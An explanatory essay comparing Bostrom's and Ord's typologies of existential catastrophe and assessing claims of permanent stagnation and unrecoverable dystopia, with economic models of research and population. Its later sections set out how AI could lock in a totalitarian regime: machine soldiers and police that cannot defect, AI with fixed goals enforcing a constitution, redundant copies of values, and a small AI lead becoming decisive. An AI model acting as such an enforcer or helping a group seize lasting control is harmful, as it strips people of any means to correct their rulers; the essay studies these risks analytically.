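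The word "ephemeral" also refers to duration, on a cosmic scale. Because nothing travels faster than light, a mature civilization would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use. Its achievements in the first few thousand years therefore hardly affect the total, and Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief". By this standard, a golden age of ten thousand years followed by irreversible decline is a flawed realization. A dark age of the same length is not an existential catastrophe if civilization fully recovers.

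### Ord's scheme of 2020

Ord (2020) writes in *The precipice* that losing humanity's potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He sorts existential catastrophes by which features of the future have become fixed, without using technology as a test. After extinction, the world will have no humans, and after an unrecoverable collapse, it will have no civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization remains intact but in a terrible form, with little or no value. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ord divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them.

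Lock-in does not require the world to stop changing, because a "set of futures" can contain more than one. A dystopia might go through wars, revolutions and changes of fashion for a million years and still be locked in, provided that none of its remaining possible futures is good. Evolutionary erosion can therefore count as lock-in even though it consists of constant change.

Bostrom's "unrecovered collapse" is one from which civilization never recovers, while Ord's "unrecoverable collapse" is one from which it cannot recover. Suppose that the survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild an industrial society at any time, but each generation prefers to go on farming until the sun ends life on Earth. Their collapse is unrecovered, so by the wording of the 2013 class it is permanent stagnation. For Ord, nothing is locked in while they can still choose to rebuild. Bostrom's general definition of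 existential risk also requires the permanent and drastic destruction of potential, so it is unclear whether he would count this scenario as an existential catastrophe.

Some later writers leave out dystopia. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations' disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, introduces existential risks as those that lead to human extinction or unrecoverable collapse, though it later quotes the broader definitions by Bostrom and Ord. Another review, *Extinction of the human species*, mentions "more esoteric dystopian scenarios" but then restricts existential risk to extinction, which excludes most of the slow catastrophes on Bostrom's lists.

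### Six scenarios in three schemes

The table below places six scenarios in each scheme. Most placements in the first two columns are Bostrom's own, while those in the last column follow from Ord's definitions.

| Scenario | 2002 | 2013 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A static world regime blocks technological progress | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Unrecoverable dystopia, if life under it has little value |
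| Society collapses and never rebuilds | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | Unrecoverable collapse |
| A repressive regime rules a posthuman world | Shriek | Flawed realization (unconsummated), if technology is mature | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Evolutionary competition erodes what people value | Whimper | Flawed realization (ephemeral) | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Rich machine society without consciousness | Shriek or whimper, depending on how it arises | Flawed realization (unconsummated) | Extinction or unrecoverable dystopia, depending on who counts as human |
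| Aliens slowly conquer an advanced civilization | Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Depends on what the aliens leave behind |

The society that never rebuilds is the easiest to place, though the typologies draw the boundaries differently. If the survivors recovered to the level of eighteenth-century Europe and stayed there, Bostrom's label would not change, because they would still have lost much of today's capability for good. But they would have cities, laws and universities, so Ord's scheme could hardly class this as a world without civilization. It would have to be a dystopia, if it counted as a catastrophe at all. The collapse would also have to be global, a condition that the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* makes explicit.

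The two regimes belong to different classes in both of Bostrom's schemes, for slightly different reasons. The 2002 scheme separates them by whether anyone has become posthuman, and the 2013 scheme by whether technology has matured. A regime that allowed some enhancement but banned further research would therefore move from the shrieks in 2002 to permanent stagnation in 2013. Bostrom says in a note that global control strong enough to monitor everyone could lead to stagnation or to a flawed realization under a "repressive totalitarian regime". Ord puts both regimes in the same class because he classifies them by the kind of civilization that is locked in, not by how advanced it is.

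Bostrom classed both evolutionary erosion and alien conquest as whimpers in 2002 but separated them in 2013. Erosion is an ephemeral realization because it follows from a flaw already present when humanity reaches maturity, namely the lack of global coordination that could stop the competition. Conquest by hostile aliens is a subsequent ruination because it is an external threat that can ruin even a well-organized civilization. The new classes reflect a difference Bostrom had already drawn in 2002, when he called erosion a weighty concern for long-term strategy but thought that people could safely leave the aliens to future generations.

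In the 2013 scheme, erosion is an ephemeral realization only in some cases, depending on when it begins and whether anything at the time of technological maturity made it inevitable. If competition had destroyed most of what people value before technology matured, there would be no good period, and the realization would be unconsummated. If humanity formed a sound singleton that unexpectedly fell apart a million years later, the competition that followed would be a subsequent ruination. Ord's scheme does not require knowing the timing or inevitability of the erosion, since all three versions end in the same dystopia.

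The unconscious machine society is the hardest to place in the 2002 scheme. Bostrom noted in an appendix that the activities evolution favours in the future may not involve any consciousness. A society that arose this way would be a whimper. If engineers built the machines without consciousness from the start, nothing would erode, and the outcome would presumably be a shriek, provided that unconscious machines count as a form of posthumanity. In the 2013 scheme, the route matters only if a good period came first. The machines are intelligent and come from Earth, so humanity has not gone extinct in Bostrom's sense, but their wealth benefits nobody. In Ord's scheme, a world without humans is an extinction, so the classification depends on whether "humans" includes the machines.

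Uncertainty about a scenario like this one can be factual or moral. Someone may be unsure whether the machines are conscious, or may know everything about them and still be unsure whether a world without consciousness would be bad. Bostrom counts moral uncertainty as a source of existential risk too. If a perfectly reliable genie offered humanity any future it wished for, he writes, it could still choose a dismally flawed one that looked like the best of all.

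### A pleasant plateau

Bostrom points out that his first two classes are purely descriptive, while the other two require a judgment of value. One can find out whether humanity has died out or stagnated without deciding what makes a future good. As a result, permanent stagnation can include worlds that many people would be glad to live in.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the category treats two very different futures as worst-case outcomes: a nuclear war that soon kills everyone, and a billion years in which people live sustainably and equitably without major technological progress. They expect that many people would reject the idea that these are morally equivalent, and they call for surveys and public deliberation to find out what people want from the far future.

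Bostrom could reply that two outcomes can belong to one category without being equally bad, and he says that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition. But he also describes the three classes other than extinction as "of comparable seriousness" to it, because each would crush all future generations. He defines a crushing harm as one that causes death or drastically reduces quality of life, and nobody on the pleasant plateau suffers either. Their lives are drastically worse only compared with the lives mature technology would have made possible. Someone who does not accept that comparison can still use the class of permanent stagnation, but has no reason to treat every case in it as an emergency.

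For Bostrom, a future counts as a flawed realization only if it loses all but a small part of the attainable value. Cremer and Kemp also overstate his view, then, when they write that he considers anything short of "the full exploitation of available matter" a failure.

The plateau does not clearly belong to any of Ord's three classes either. Humanity and civilization survive, and conditions are not terrible. One can call it a dystopia only by comparing it with everything humanity might have achieved, which is an odd use of the word for a just and comfortable society. Yet if lock-in on the plateau destroys most of humanity's potential, it meets Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe.

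### Typologies of causes and paths

All three schemes classify a catastrophe by its result, so they are little help in working out how it might come about. Sundaram and Mani distinguish such definitional taxonomies from those that focus on causes and processes. Two of the best-known process taxonomies appeared in 2018.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which first appeared in 2018, accept Bostrom's account of the outcome that humanity should avoid. Their complaint is that researchers have concentrated on spectacular events that lead to it directly. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

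Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, the vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the point of contact between them. An earthquake, for example, is a serious risk only to a city that lies in an earthquake zone and has fragile buildings or institutions. Liu and colleagues give no units for the terms, so the formula is more a way of organizing research than a calculation. The formula shows that people can reduce a risk by working on any of the three.

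Liu and colleagues then sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some come with being human, such as the need for a constant supply of food and air. Some result from omission, such as the lack of global institutions to coordinate work on existential risks, and others from negligence, such as a world food supply that depends on monocultures of a few staple crops. Governments maintain some on purpose, such as nuclear forces ready to launch on warning, which are more prone to accidents but also a stronger deterrent. Liu and colleagues sort exposure in a similar way, and give a small-scale example: after Hurricane Katrina, the American government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans although it knew the city would remain unsafe.

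Even a minor hazard may destroy a society that is vulnerable enough. Liu and colleagues suggest that humanity might defeat a pandemic or avert a nuclear war, then succumb to social strife or ecosystem collapse a few decades later. They call such endings "boring apocalypses". "Boring" describes the causes better than the speed, because the historians they draw on disagree about how quickly civilizations fall. Jared Diamond describes long, complicated declines, while Niall Ferguson compares a civilization to a sandcastle that can collapse when one more grain is added.

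Ferguson describes a catastrophe in which vulnerabilities build up for decades, and then a small shock brings everything down within months. If nobody survived, this would be a bang in Bostrom's 2002 scheme, because the extinction itself was sudden. In the later schemes it would be extinction, regardless of speed. None of the schemes has a category for the decades in which people could have repaired the damage, though that period matters most for prevention.

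Liu and colleagues also complain that Bostrom offers little guidance for telling existential risks apart, because his grid puts them all in one box. They overlook his four classes, which they mention only in an endnote. Their complaint is fair about causes, though, since two scenarios in the same class may share only their result.

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, break each scenario into three parts: which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or contain it. In an asteroid strike, for instance, the food supply fails because dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, and humanity may have had no means of deflecting the asteroid. A supervolcano or a nuclear war could block sunlight in the same way. Avin and colleagues conclude that food sources that do not need sunlight may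 be worth developing, since they would help in all three cases.

The outcome schemes don't show this similarity, because the three disasters might end in extinction, collapse or a full recovery. The third component also allows finer distinctions. A pandemic that starts because a country neglects to monitor animal diseases requires a different policy from one that starts with a laboratory leak, even if the two kill the same number of people.

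Both frameworks work best for catastrophes in which something breaks down. Avin and colleagues define a critical system by its importance for human survival and measure a catastrophe by loss of life. A static world regime could keep water clean and harvests reliable for a million years without any critical system failing. Of the six scenarios in the table, their framework best fits the society that never rebuilds, though it explains the collapse better than the failure to recover.

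Liu and colleagues consider a wider range of factors. Their vulnerabilities include competitive pressures that erode resilience, and their exposures include economic and political processes that pursue originally legitimate goals in increasingly perverse ways. These come close to evolutionary erosion. But Liu and colleagues also hold that a vulnerability cannot become an existential risk without some external input, however small. Erosion needs no outside shock, because the competition itself causes the damage, and a pleasant plateau may involve neither a shock nor any damage. Classifying such cases requires a typology based on the kind of future humanity ends up with.

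*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum et al., 2019) classifies the whole path that civilization takes for as long as it could exist. On a status quo trajectory, civilization stays broadly as it is now. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical technology sets it on a fundamentally different course, and on an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth.

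Considering humanity's whole trajectory is a useful check on claims about stagnation. Bostrom's class requires that humanity never reach maturity, so a plateau of ten thousand years is not enough to qualify, even if it looks permanent to the people living through it. Baum and colleagues think it unlikely that the status quo will persist into the distant future, especially given long-term astronomical processes. A static regime would therefore follow a status quo trajectory for a while and then leave it in one direction or another.

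The four trajectories are much less useful for judging whether a future is good. A machine society full of happy minds and one without any consciousness could both result from the same technological transformation. A civilization that spreads through the galaxy is on an astronomical trajectory whether it flourishes or competition has eliminated everything people value. Bostrom would call the flourishing civilization a success and the other a flawed realization.

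## Judging a claim of permanent stagnation

Anyone who claims that humanity could stagnate permanently has to name a cause that stops technical progress and explain why progress would never resume. The explanation is much harder to find than the cause, because many halts in history have ended. The city of Rome had about a million inhabitants in the first two centuries AD and did not have that many again until the twentieth century, according to the online *End Notes* to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*. Even a worldwide halt of that length would not count as permanent stagnation in Bostrom's 2013 scheme.

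In 2002 Bostrom judged a crunch much less likely than a bang, but he added that crunches would deserve a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially. Twenty years later MacAskill pointed to a long decline in American productivity growth, interrupted only briefly in the late 1990s.

### Recovery after a collapse

The first cause on Bostrom's 2002 list is resource depletion that prevents recovery from a collapse. By 2013 he held that any claim of permanent collapse must explain why nobody rebuilds, and he offered three possible explanations. The collapse might permanently destroy a critical resource, the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly, or someone might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilization, and that knowledge could not be erased.

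There is still a great deal of coal, the obvious candidate for the missing resource because most countries industrialized with it. What We Owe The Future estimates that surface coal reserves held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, slightly more than the world obtained from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. One American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, holds about 24 exajoules, more than half of all the energy the world used from 1800 to 1850. Survivors could therefore repeat the industrial revolution with surface coal, unless today's civilization burns it first. Argentina and Brazil began industrializing mainly with hydropower, oil and gas, but they could buy machinery from countries that had already industrialized, which survivors of a global collapse could not do.

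Survivors would also need knowledge and enough people to use it. According to MacAskill's notes, at least 230,000 libraries are in countries that have no mutual defence pact with a nuclear power, so many would probably survive a nuclear war. If a catastrophe killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, roughly as many as lived in 2500 BC. The comparison is imperfect, as an analogy in the notes shows: a six-year-old can be healthy at twenty kilograms, but an adult who shrinks to that weight will die. Small populations can also lose skills. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, Tasmanians gradually stopped making complex tools, and their last bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

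Ecological destruction might block recovery even where coal and books survive. In a passage quoted in the Crooked Timber blog post *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), MacAskill grants that extreme heat would be disastrous for poor tropical countries but expects temperate regions to "emerge relatively unscathed". According to his notes, even fifteen degrees of warming would not push North America, Europe or China past the temperatures that kill the major food crops. This is a reason to think that survivors could farm, but it is less reassuring about the wars that such warming might help to start.

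The evidence makes recovery likely but not certain. Nobody knows whether the Americas would have industrialized without European conquest, or how long it would have taken. MacAskill's argument that survivors would find it easier to industrialize relies on their existing knowledge of industry.

### Regimes, heredity and technical limits

A world government could stop progress deliberately. Past halts are a poor guide to how long a global halt might last, because they were local. Scientific progress in the Islamic world slowed markedly sometime between 1200 and 1400, though historians dispute the date and extent. In the eighteenth century Ottoman presses printed about 50,000 books, while European presses printed a billion. But progress continued elsewhere, and the Ottomans' neighbours gave them a model and a reason to change, which a regime that ruled the whole world would lack.

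What We Owe The Future nevertheless argues that such a halt would end. MacAskill thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could make a set of values permanent, but he reasons that a world with AGI would not be stagnating. Without AGI, he expects cultures to keep changing for thousands of years until one of them restarts growth. However, a world with AGI could still stagnate if a government used AI to watch its citizens and forbade anyone to use it for research. Bostrom imagines a similar regime, whose surveillance and neurochemical manipulation make its overthrow impossible.

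The "dysgenic" scenario is much weaker. Bostrom himself discounted it, citing rising IQ scores, genetic engineering and the slowness of natural selection. He admitted, though, that nobody had settled whether the rise in scores reflected real gains in ability.

None of these grounds addresses the premise, a negative correlation "in some places" between intellectual achievement and fertility. Schooling raises achievement, and demographers expect fertility to fall as more women go to school, so the correlation could appear even if genes made no difference. The word "dysgenic" also comes from eugenics, and using it brings a judgment about whose children a society needs into what looks like a neutral list of hazards.

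The last cause is technical difficulty. New ideas seem to be getting harder to find. The estimates in MacAskill's notes imply that American research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, and he assumes that each doubling of the level of technology takes four times as much research as the one before. If annual research never rises again and the next doubling takes 50 years, the three after it would take 200, 800 and 3,200 years. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take about 17 million years, a small part of the billion or so years that Earth may remain habitable.

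Rising difficulty therefore slows progress without ending it. Progress would end only if research declined or reached a step that no amount of research could achieve. An impossible step would count as a crunch in the 2002 scheme if it kept humans from becoming posthuman. It would not count as permanent stagnation in the 2013 scheme, because Bostrom defines technological maturity by what is feasible, and a civilization that has done everything feasible is mature.

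### The chance of breaking out

Bostrom argued in 2013 that a plateau becomes less likely the longer it has to last. Over a long enough time, something will probably disturb it, and civilization will either advance to maturity or collapse and perhaps go extinct.

Suppose a stagnant world has a 1% chance of escaping stagnation each century. The probability that it is still stagnant after n centuries is 0.99^n, which is 37% after 10,000 years and 0.004% after 100,000. Half of such worlds would escape within about 6,900 years. For a world to have an even chance of staying stagnant for a billion years, its chance of escaping would have to be about one in 14 million per century.

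This calculation assumes that the chance does not fall towards zero. The table compares it with two alternatives. In one, the chance starts at 1% and falls each century to 99% of its previous value. In the other, the chance is equally likely to be always 1% or always zero.

| Time | Still stuck if the chance stays at 1% | Still stuck if the chance shrinks | Still stuck if the chance may be zero |
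|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 10,000 years | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| 100,000 years | 0.004% | 37% | 50% |
| 1 billion years | Almost 0 | 37% | 50% |

A plateau can last forever only if the chances of breaking out in all future centuries add up to a finite total. In the shrinking case they add up to 1, which leaves a 37% probability of never escaping. With a slower decline, every plateau would eventually end. But if the chance were 1% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, 85% of plateaus would still be in place after a billion years.

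The chance of escape might shrink over time if a regime learned from each failed revolt, or if survivors gradually forgot what their ancestors knew. It would also shrink if the population did. If the chance is proportional to the number of people, and that number falls by 1% a year, the chance of escape over the whole future is about 1%, the same as over a single century when the chance is constant.

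A plateau may also end in extinction. If the 1% chance of breaking out consisted of a 0.2% chance of renewed progress and a 0.8% chance of extinction, the plateau would almost certainly end within 100,000 years, but in four cases out of five it would end with humanity extinct. Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a plateau would last, but a weaker reason to expect that humanity would reach maturity.

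An endless cycle of collapse and recovery needs an even more peculiar cause. It must be strong enough to destroy civilization worldwide but too weak to kill everyone, and it must recur every time, even as conditions vary and people try hard to learn from their predecessors. What We Owe The Future shows why one collapse should still raise our estimate of the risk of another. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a theory that puts the risk of collapse in the coming century at 1%, and gives a 10% chance to a theory that puts it at 40%. Their overall estimate is about 5%. After one collapse and a recovery, the second theory is much more credible, and the estimate for the next collapse rises to 33%. But in this example the estimate can never exceed 40%, however many collapses occur, and at that rate the chance of ten in a row is about one in ten thousand.

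Bostrom adds that if long series of cycles were common, it would be surprising for people today to find themselves in the first cycle. This argument depends on disputed assumptions about how to reason from one's own place in history, so it adds little to the objection that a suitable cause is hard to find.

### Growth with a shrinking population

MacAskill's chapter on stagnation combines the rising difficulty of research with falling birth rates. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), another Crooked Timber post, reads him as arguing that stagnation is inevitable. His notes support a weaker claim, because he expects some culture to restart growth eventually. Growth could still slow well before the population falls. A calculation quoted in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* attributes 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s to changes that cannot continue indefinitely.

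The most precise account of what follows when population does fall comes from the Stanford economist Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*. People in his model discover ideas as they work, and everyone benefits from every idea. The growth of knowledge depends on the number of people, N, and the existing stock of knowledge, A:

Growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ / A^β

Here α is a constant, λ measures how much additional people contribute to research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When the population shrinks at a constant rate η, the growth of knowledge falls towards zero and income per person approaches a ceiling. In the simplest case, with λ = 1 and income proportional to knowledge, the ceiling is (1 + βg/η)^(1/β) times today's income, where g is today's growth rate.

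The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. If the population falls by 1% a year, all the work it will ever do equals a hundred years of work by the present population. With g also at 1% and β at 3, a value based on American data, income stops rising at about 1.6 times its present level. If ideas did not get harder to find, it would stop at 2.7 times. Jones reports that knowledge would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level, but those figures match a population decline of 0.5% a year. At 1%, his formula gives roughly 50 to 75 years.

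In the outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet", living standards stagnate "for a population that gradually vanishes". This is a dubious example of permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense because it ends in extinction. If eight billion people declined by 1% a year, only one would be left after about 2,300 years. If the population stabilized first, the same model implies that knowledge would grow forever, but ever more slowly. A small, stable population is therefore much less dangerous than a declining one. For a stable population never to advance, the model needs another assumption, such as that knowledge decays, as it did in Tasmania, or that the market becomes too small to reward research.

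Jones then lets people choose how many children to have. Parents ignore most of the benefit that their children's ideas bring to everyone else, so they have too few children. A policy such as a fertility subsidy could put the economy on a path where population and income both grow forever, but only if it came early enough. As the population falls, knowledge per person rises and one more person's ideas add less, until even the best policy for each generation allows the population to shrink. In Jones's example, this happens once productivity growth has fallen to 0.1% a year. If growth starts at 1%, his equations imply that the fall takes roughly two centuries.

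The trap depends on what people want. A later generation could still have large families for other reasons, as some groups already do. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group growing by 2% a year while everyone else declined by 1%, the group would be a majority within about 230 years, provided its children stayed in it and kept having large families. Jones mentions this possibility and insists that his results are not a forecast.

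### Research by machines

Jones also says AI could keep living standards rising while the population falls. How much AI would change his result depends on whether it helps researchers or replaces them.

Suppose that AI made every researcher ten times as productive, but that each discovery still required a person. In the example above, the ceiling would rise from 1.6 to 3.1 times today's income. There would still be a ceiling because the total amount of research would be finite and ideas would keep getting harder to find. If a fixed number of machines could do research without people, there would be no ceiling, because research could never fall below what the machines contributed. Growth would still slow, as it does with a constant human population. If the number of machines grew by 3% a year, knowledge would eventually grow by a steady 1% a year.

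Growth could be faster still if the economy used its rising output to build more machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, finds that standard models generally predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. It also describes models in which automation is almost complete but the few tasks left to people limit growth. Regulation could also limit growth, though a ban on machine research would prevent it permanently only if every later government kept the ban.

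MacAskill's priorities have shifted accordingly. His 2022 notes cited expert surveys implying at least a 25% chance that AGI was more than a century away. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he described his new work as preparing for human-level AI that might arrive within a few years and bring "extremely rapid technological advancement". If he is right, a shortage of researchers is no longer a plausible cause of permanent stagnation, but a collapse or a hostile regime could still cause it.

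Machines might make population decline harder to reverse. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) considers a future in which depopulation lowers living standards, people then give up less by having children, and the population recovers. It argues that AI would prevent this recovery by keeping life comfortable. The paper asserts this effect without demonstrating it, and comfort might just as well make children easier to raise. But if both predictions came true, technology would advance while humans disappeared, and the outcome would depend on whether the remaining machines were conscious and used their abilities well.

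### A contented plateau

Even a halt that was certain to last forever might not be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp's equitable, sustainable plateau counts as a catastrophe only when compared with a future that its inhabitants never see.

Bostrom makes the comparison by adding up lives. He assumes for simplicity that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whether or not the person already exists. His most conservative estimate of what humanity loses by extinction, 10^16 lives, assumes that nobody leaves Earth, so the contented plateau loses nothing by this measure. But if the measure is his estimate of 10^52 lives for a civilization of software minds spread through space, the plateau achieves one part in 10^36 of what was possible.

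One can reject the larger number on factual or moral grounds. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* calls the longtermist vision of the far future "fanciful". If it is, a world that stays on Earth gives up much less than Bostrom supposes. Someone who thinks the vision is feasible may still deny that failing to create a person is a loss. They care about how well people live, so they would consider the plateau a drastic loss only if mature technology would offer much better lives.

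Some of Bostrom's arguments do not rely on counting lives. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics partly on loyalty to humanity's shared projects, including "potentially endless quests for scientific knowledge". A permanent halt would end some of those projects early, but Adams also includes justice, peace and the arts, which could flourish on the plateau. Bostrom also argues that people today may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, and should preserve the ability to find out and act on it. This is a better objection to a permanent plateau, since even contented inhabitants could discover that they had been wrong. They could keep studying ethics without new technology, but might lack the means to act on their conclusions.

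The argument from uncertainty applies most clearly when someone imposes the halt. If a government has removed the choice to resume research, humanity has suffered a real loss even if everyone is content, because it no longer has the options it would keep if each generation were free to resume.

Bostrom also doubts that a low-technology world is as safe as it looks. He compares humanity to a rocket that can save fuel by hovering but will crash when the fuel runs out. According to the estimate in his 2002 paper, an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits Earth about once every half a million years. At that rate, there would be about 2,000 impacts in a billion years. Most would probably be too small to kill everyone, but a society that could not deflect the largest ones would be unlikely to survive the full billion years.

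## Judging a claim of unrecoverable dystopia

Anyone who predicts an unrecoverable dystopia has to show that the future would have little or no value and that nobody could ever change it for the better. Evidence for one claim tends to weaken the other, because the most obviously terrible dystopias give people the strongest reasons to rebel, and the ones that would last most easily may be those that their inhabitants like.

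### Who wants the dystopia

According to the EA Forum's *Dystopia*, Ord calls a dystopia undesired if nobody living in it wants it, enforced if some do, and desired if most or all do.

Undesired dystopias usually come from competition. Shortform, a book-summary service, illustrates Ord's idea with a race for low costs and high incomes that leaves most people in bleak conditions on extremely low wages. Each employer might prefer to pay more but would lose business to rivals, so wages fall everywhere although nobody wanted them to. But if some owners profit from the result and block every reform, somebody does want it, and the dystopia counts as enforced rather than undesired.

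The usual examples of an enforced dystopia are George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and, arguably, North Korea. The economist Bryan Caplan describes a slower route to one in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In his scenario, other regions copy the European Union, trading blocs grow into political unions, and the unions merge. A global environmental agency might speed this up, since it would need power over much of each member's economy. The resulting world government begins as a democracy and later decays into totalitarianism, with no free country left outside it. This requires no coup, but at some point the rulers must refuse to give up power.

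A desired dystopia can arise without a tyrant. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers a future in which people can choose the preferences of their children and of the artificial minds they build. If nearly all parents gave their children their own moral convictions, and these included a serious mistake, every generation would be content and eventually nobody would be able to notice the error. Caplan worries less about parents, whom he expects to want healthier, smarter and better-looking children who are otherwise as diverse as people are today, than about governments, which might breed for obedience. He may be right about looks and intelligence, but parents in a devout community could easily agree on which beliefs their children should never abandon.

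An enforced dystopia can also turn into a desired one. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a dictator with advanced AI would probably endorse the regime, because someone would have designed them to. Caplan makes a similar point about psychiatric drugs and genetic engineering, and compares the result to *Brave New World*. If dystopias were classified by how many of their inhabitants want them, such a regime would change from enforced to desired just as resistance became impossible. It therefore matters how the inhabitants came to want the regime, and whether they could have come to want something else.

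### What ended past regimes

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin's death, and China moved away from totalitarianism soon after Mao's. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or whether the world was lucky. He admits that there are very few cases, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one, but he thinks most of the evidence points to luck.

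| What ended or weakened regimes | Example | What might prevent it in future | What could still go wrong for the rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Coups and revolutions in many states | Surveillance; an automated army and police | Failures in the machines they rely on |
| Succession | Khrushchev after Stalin; Deng after Mao | Life extension; AI rulers | Quarrels among the rulers |
| Outside rivals | The defeat of Nazi Germany | World government; weapons that favour defence | Secession; an alien civilization |
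| Drift of belief | Loss of faith among Soviet officials | Isolation; screening of officials; AI with fixed goals | Changes in the AI's goals as it learns |

Caplan gives popular revolt the least weight. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007), he had already criticized the economist Ludwig von Mises for overestimating how much the threat of revolution restrains dictators.

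Caplan therefore doubts that better surveillance would prolong a totalitarian regime. After Stalin, the Soviet government could keep the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real danger came from secret sceptics inside the party, whom cameras could not identify. Caplan thinks that brain scans or genetic tests might one day find such people. But watching behaviour and detecting beliefs are less distinct than his argument requires. A system that analysed everything officials wrote and said for thirty years might identify many sceptics without brain scans.

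Automation could matter more than surveillance. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that many coups succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. A government whose soldiers and police were loyal machines would not face this danger, and unarmed citizens would have little chance against it.

Succession did more damage to totalitarian regimes than revolt did. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but released most of its slave labourers. By 1985 the party was running short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated beyond his control. Caplan thinks the Politburo could have avoided the collapse by considering only hard-liners for leader. He also thinks Stalin and Mao, who faced no serious internal threat, would still be in power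 if medicine could have kept them in peak condition.

Life extension would do much less for the typical dictator. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. This suggests that most would soon lose power for some other reason, so a dictator who did not age would still need protection from his colleagues to rule indefinitely.

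MacAskill imagines a Stalin who solves that problem by filling every post in the Politburo, army and police with a copy of his own mind. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people have partly selfish goals, so copies of one person could come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. An AI designed to care about the regime and not about itself would be safer for the rulers.

### World government and the outside world

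Foreign countries threatened totalitarian regimes both by conquest and by being visibly better places to live. Caplan considers the second threat especially damaging because senior officials, including future leaders, were the most likely to travel abroad and see the difference. A regime could cut off contact, as Albania and North Korea did, but it would then stop learning from other countries and eventually become too weak to defend itself.

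A world government could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no direct evidence that a better life was possible. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to apply than "avoid dangerous change". A few totalitarian states that fought one another forever, as in Orwell's novel, could be nearly as stable. They would be in danger if a region seceded, became freer and made the rest look bad.

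Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the problem is what happens if it later decays. Bostrom also thought a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might let one country take over the world by force, but Caplan found it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough secret for long enough.

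MacAskill has since offered a reason to side with Bostrom. If AI speeds up AI research, progress could accelerate so sharply that even a small lead would soon become decisive, and the leading country would not have to keep its secrets for decades. The disagreement is now largely about how fast progress would accelerate and how quickly rivals could copy the leader.

MacAskill also argues that a regime might last without ruling the whole world. If the most advanced weapons possible favour defence, every power could hold its territory indefinitely, especially once territories are separate star systems. Even so, citizens of a miserable star system could still compare their lives with those in a happier one, unless their rulers controlled communication or had designed them not to care.

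### Values stored in machines

Even a world government with no rivals could change if its leaders changed their minds. AI might remove this last source of instability by preserving the original values. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, give that AGI control over the machines that serve as soldiers and police, and keep copies in many places. If the rulers doubted a later version, they could reload the original and consult it. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

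The storage itself is not difficult. If a computer keeps several copies of each piece of data and regularly restores them all to the majority value, the chance of a lasting error falls exponentially with the number of copies. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in any year. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 years. With 41 copies, a file of 10^15 bits would have about a 1 in 4.5 million chance of containing any wrong bits after a billion years.

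These figures assume that errors are independent, but a meteor strike on the data centre would cause many errors at once. Finnveden and colleagues therefore recommend keeping copies all over the Earth and eventually on other planets. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. A civilization of machines could also survive many worldwide disasters, because these usually do harm by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could use other energy sources.

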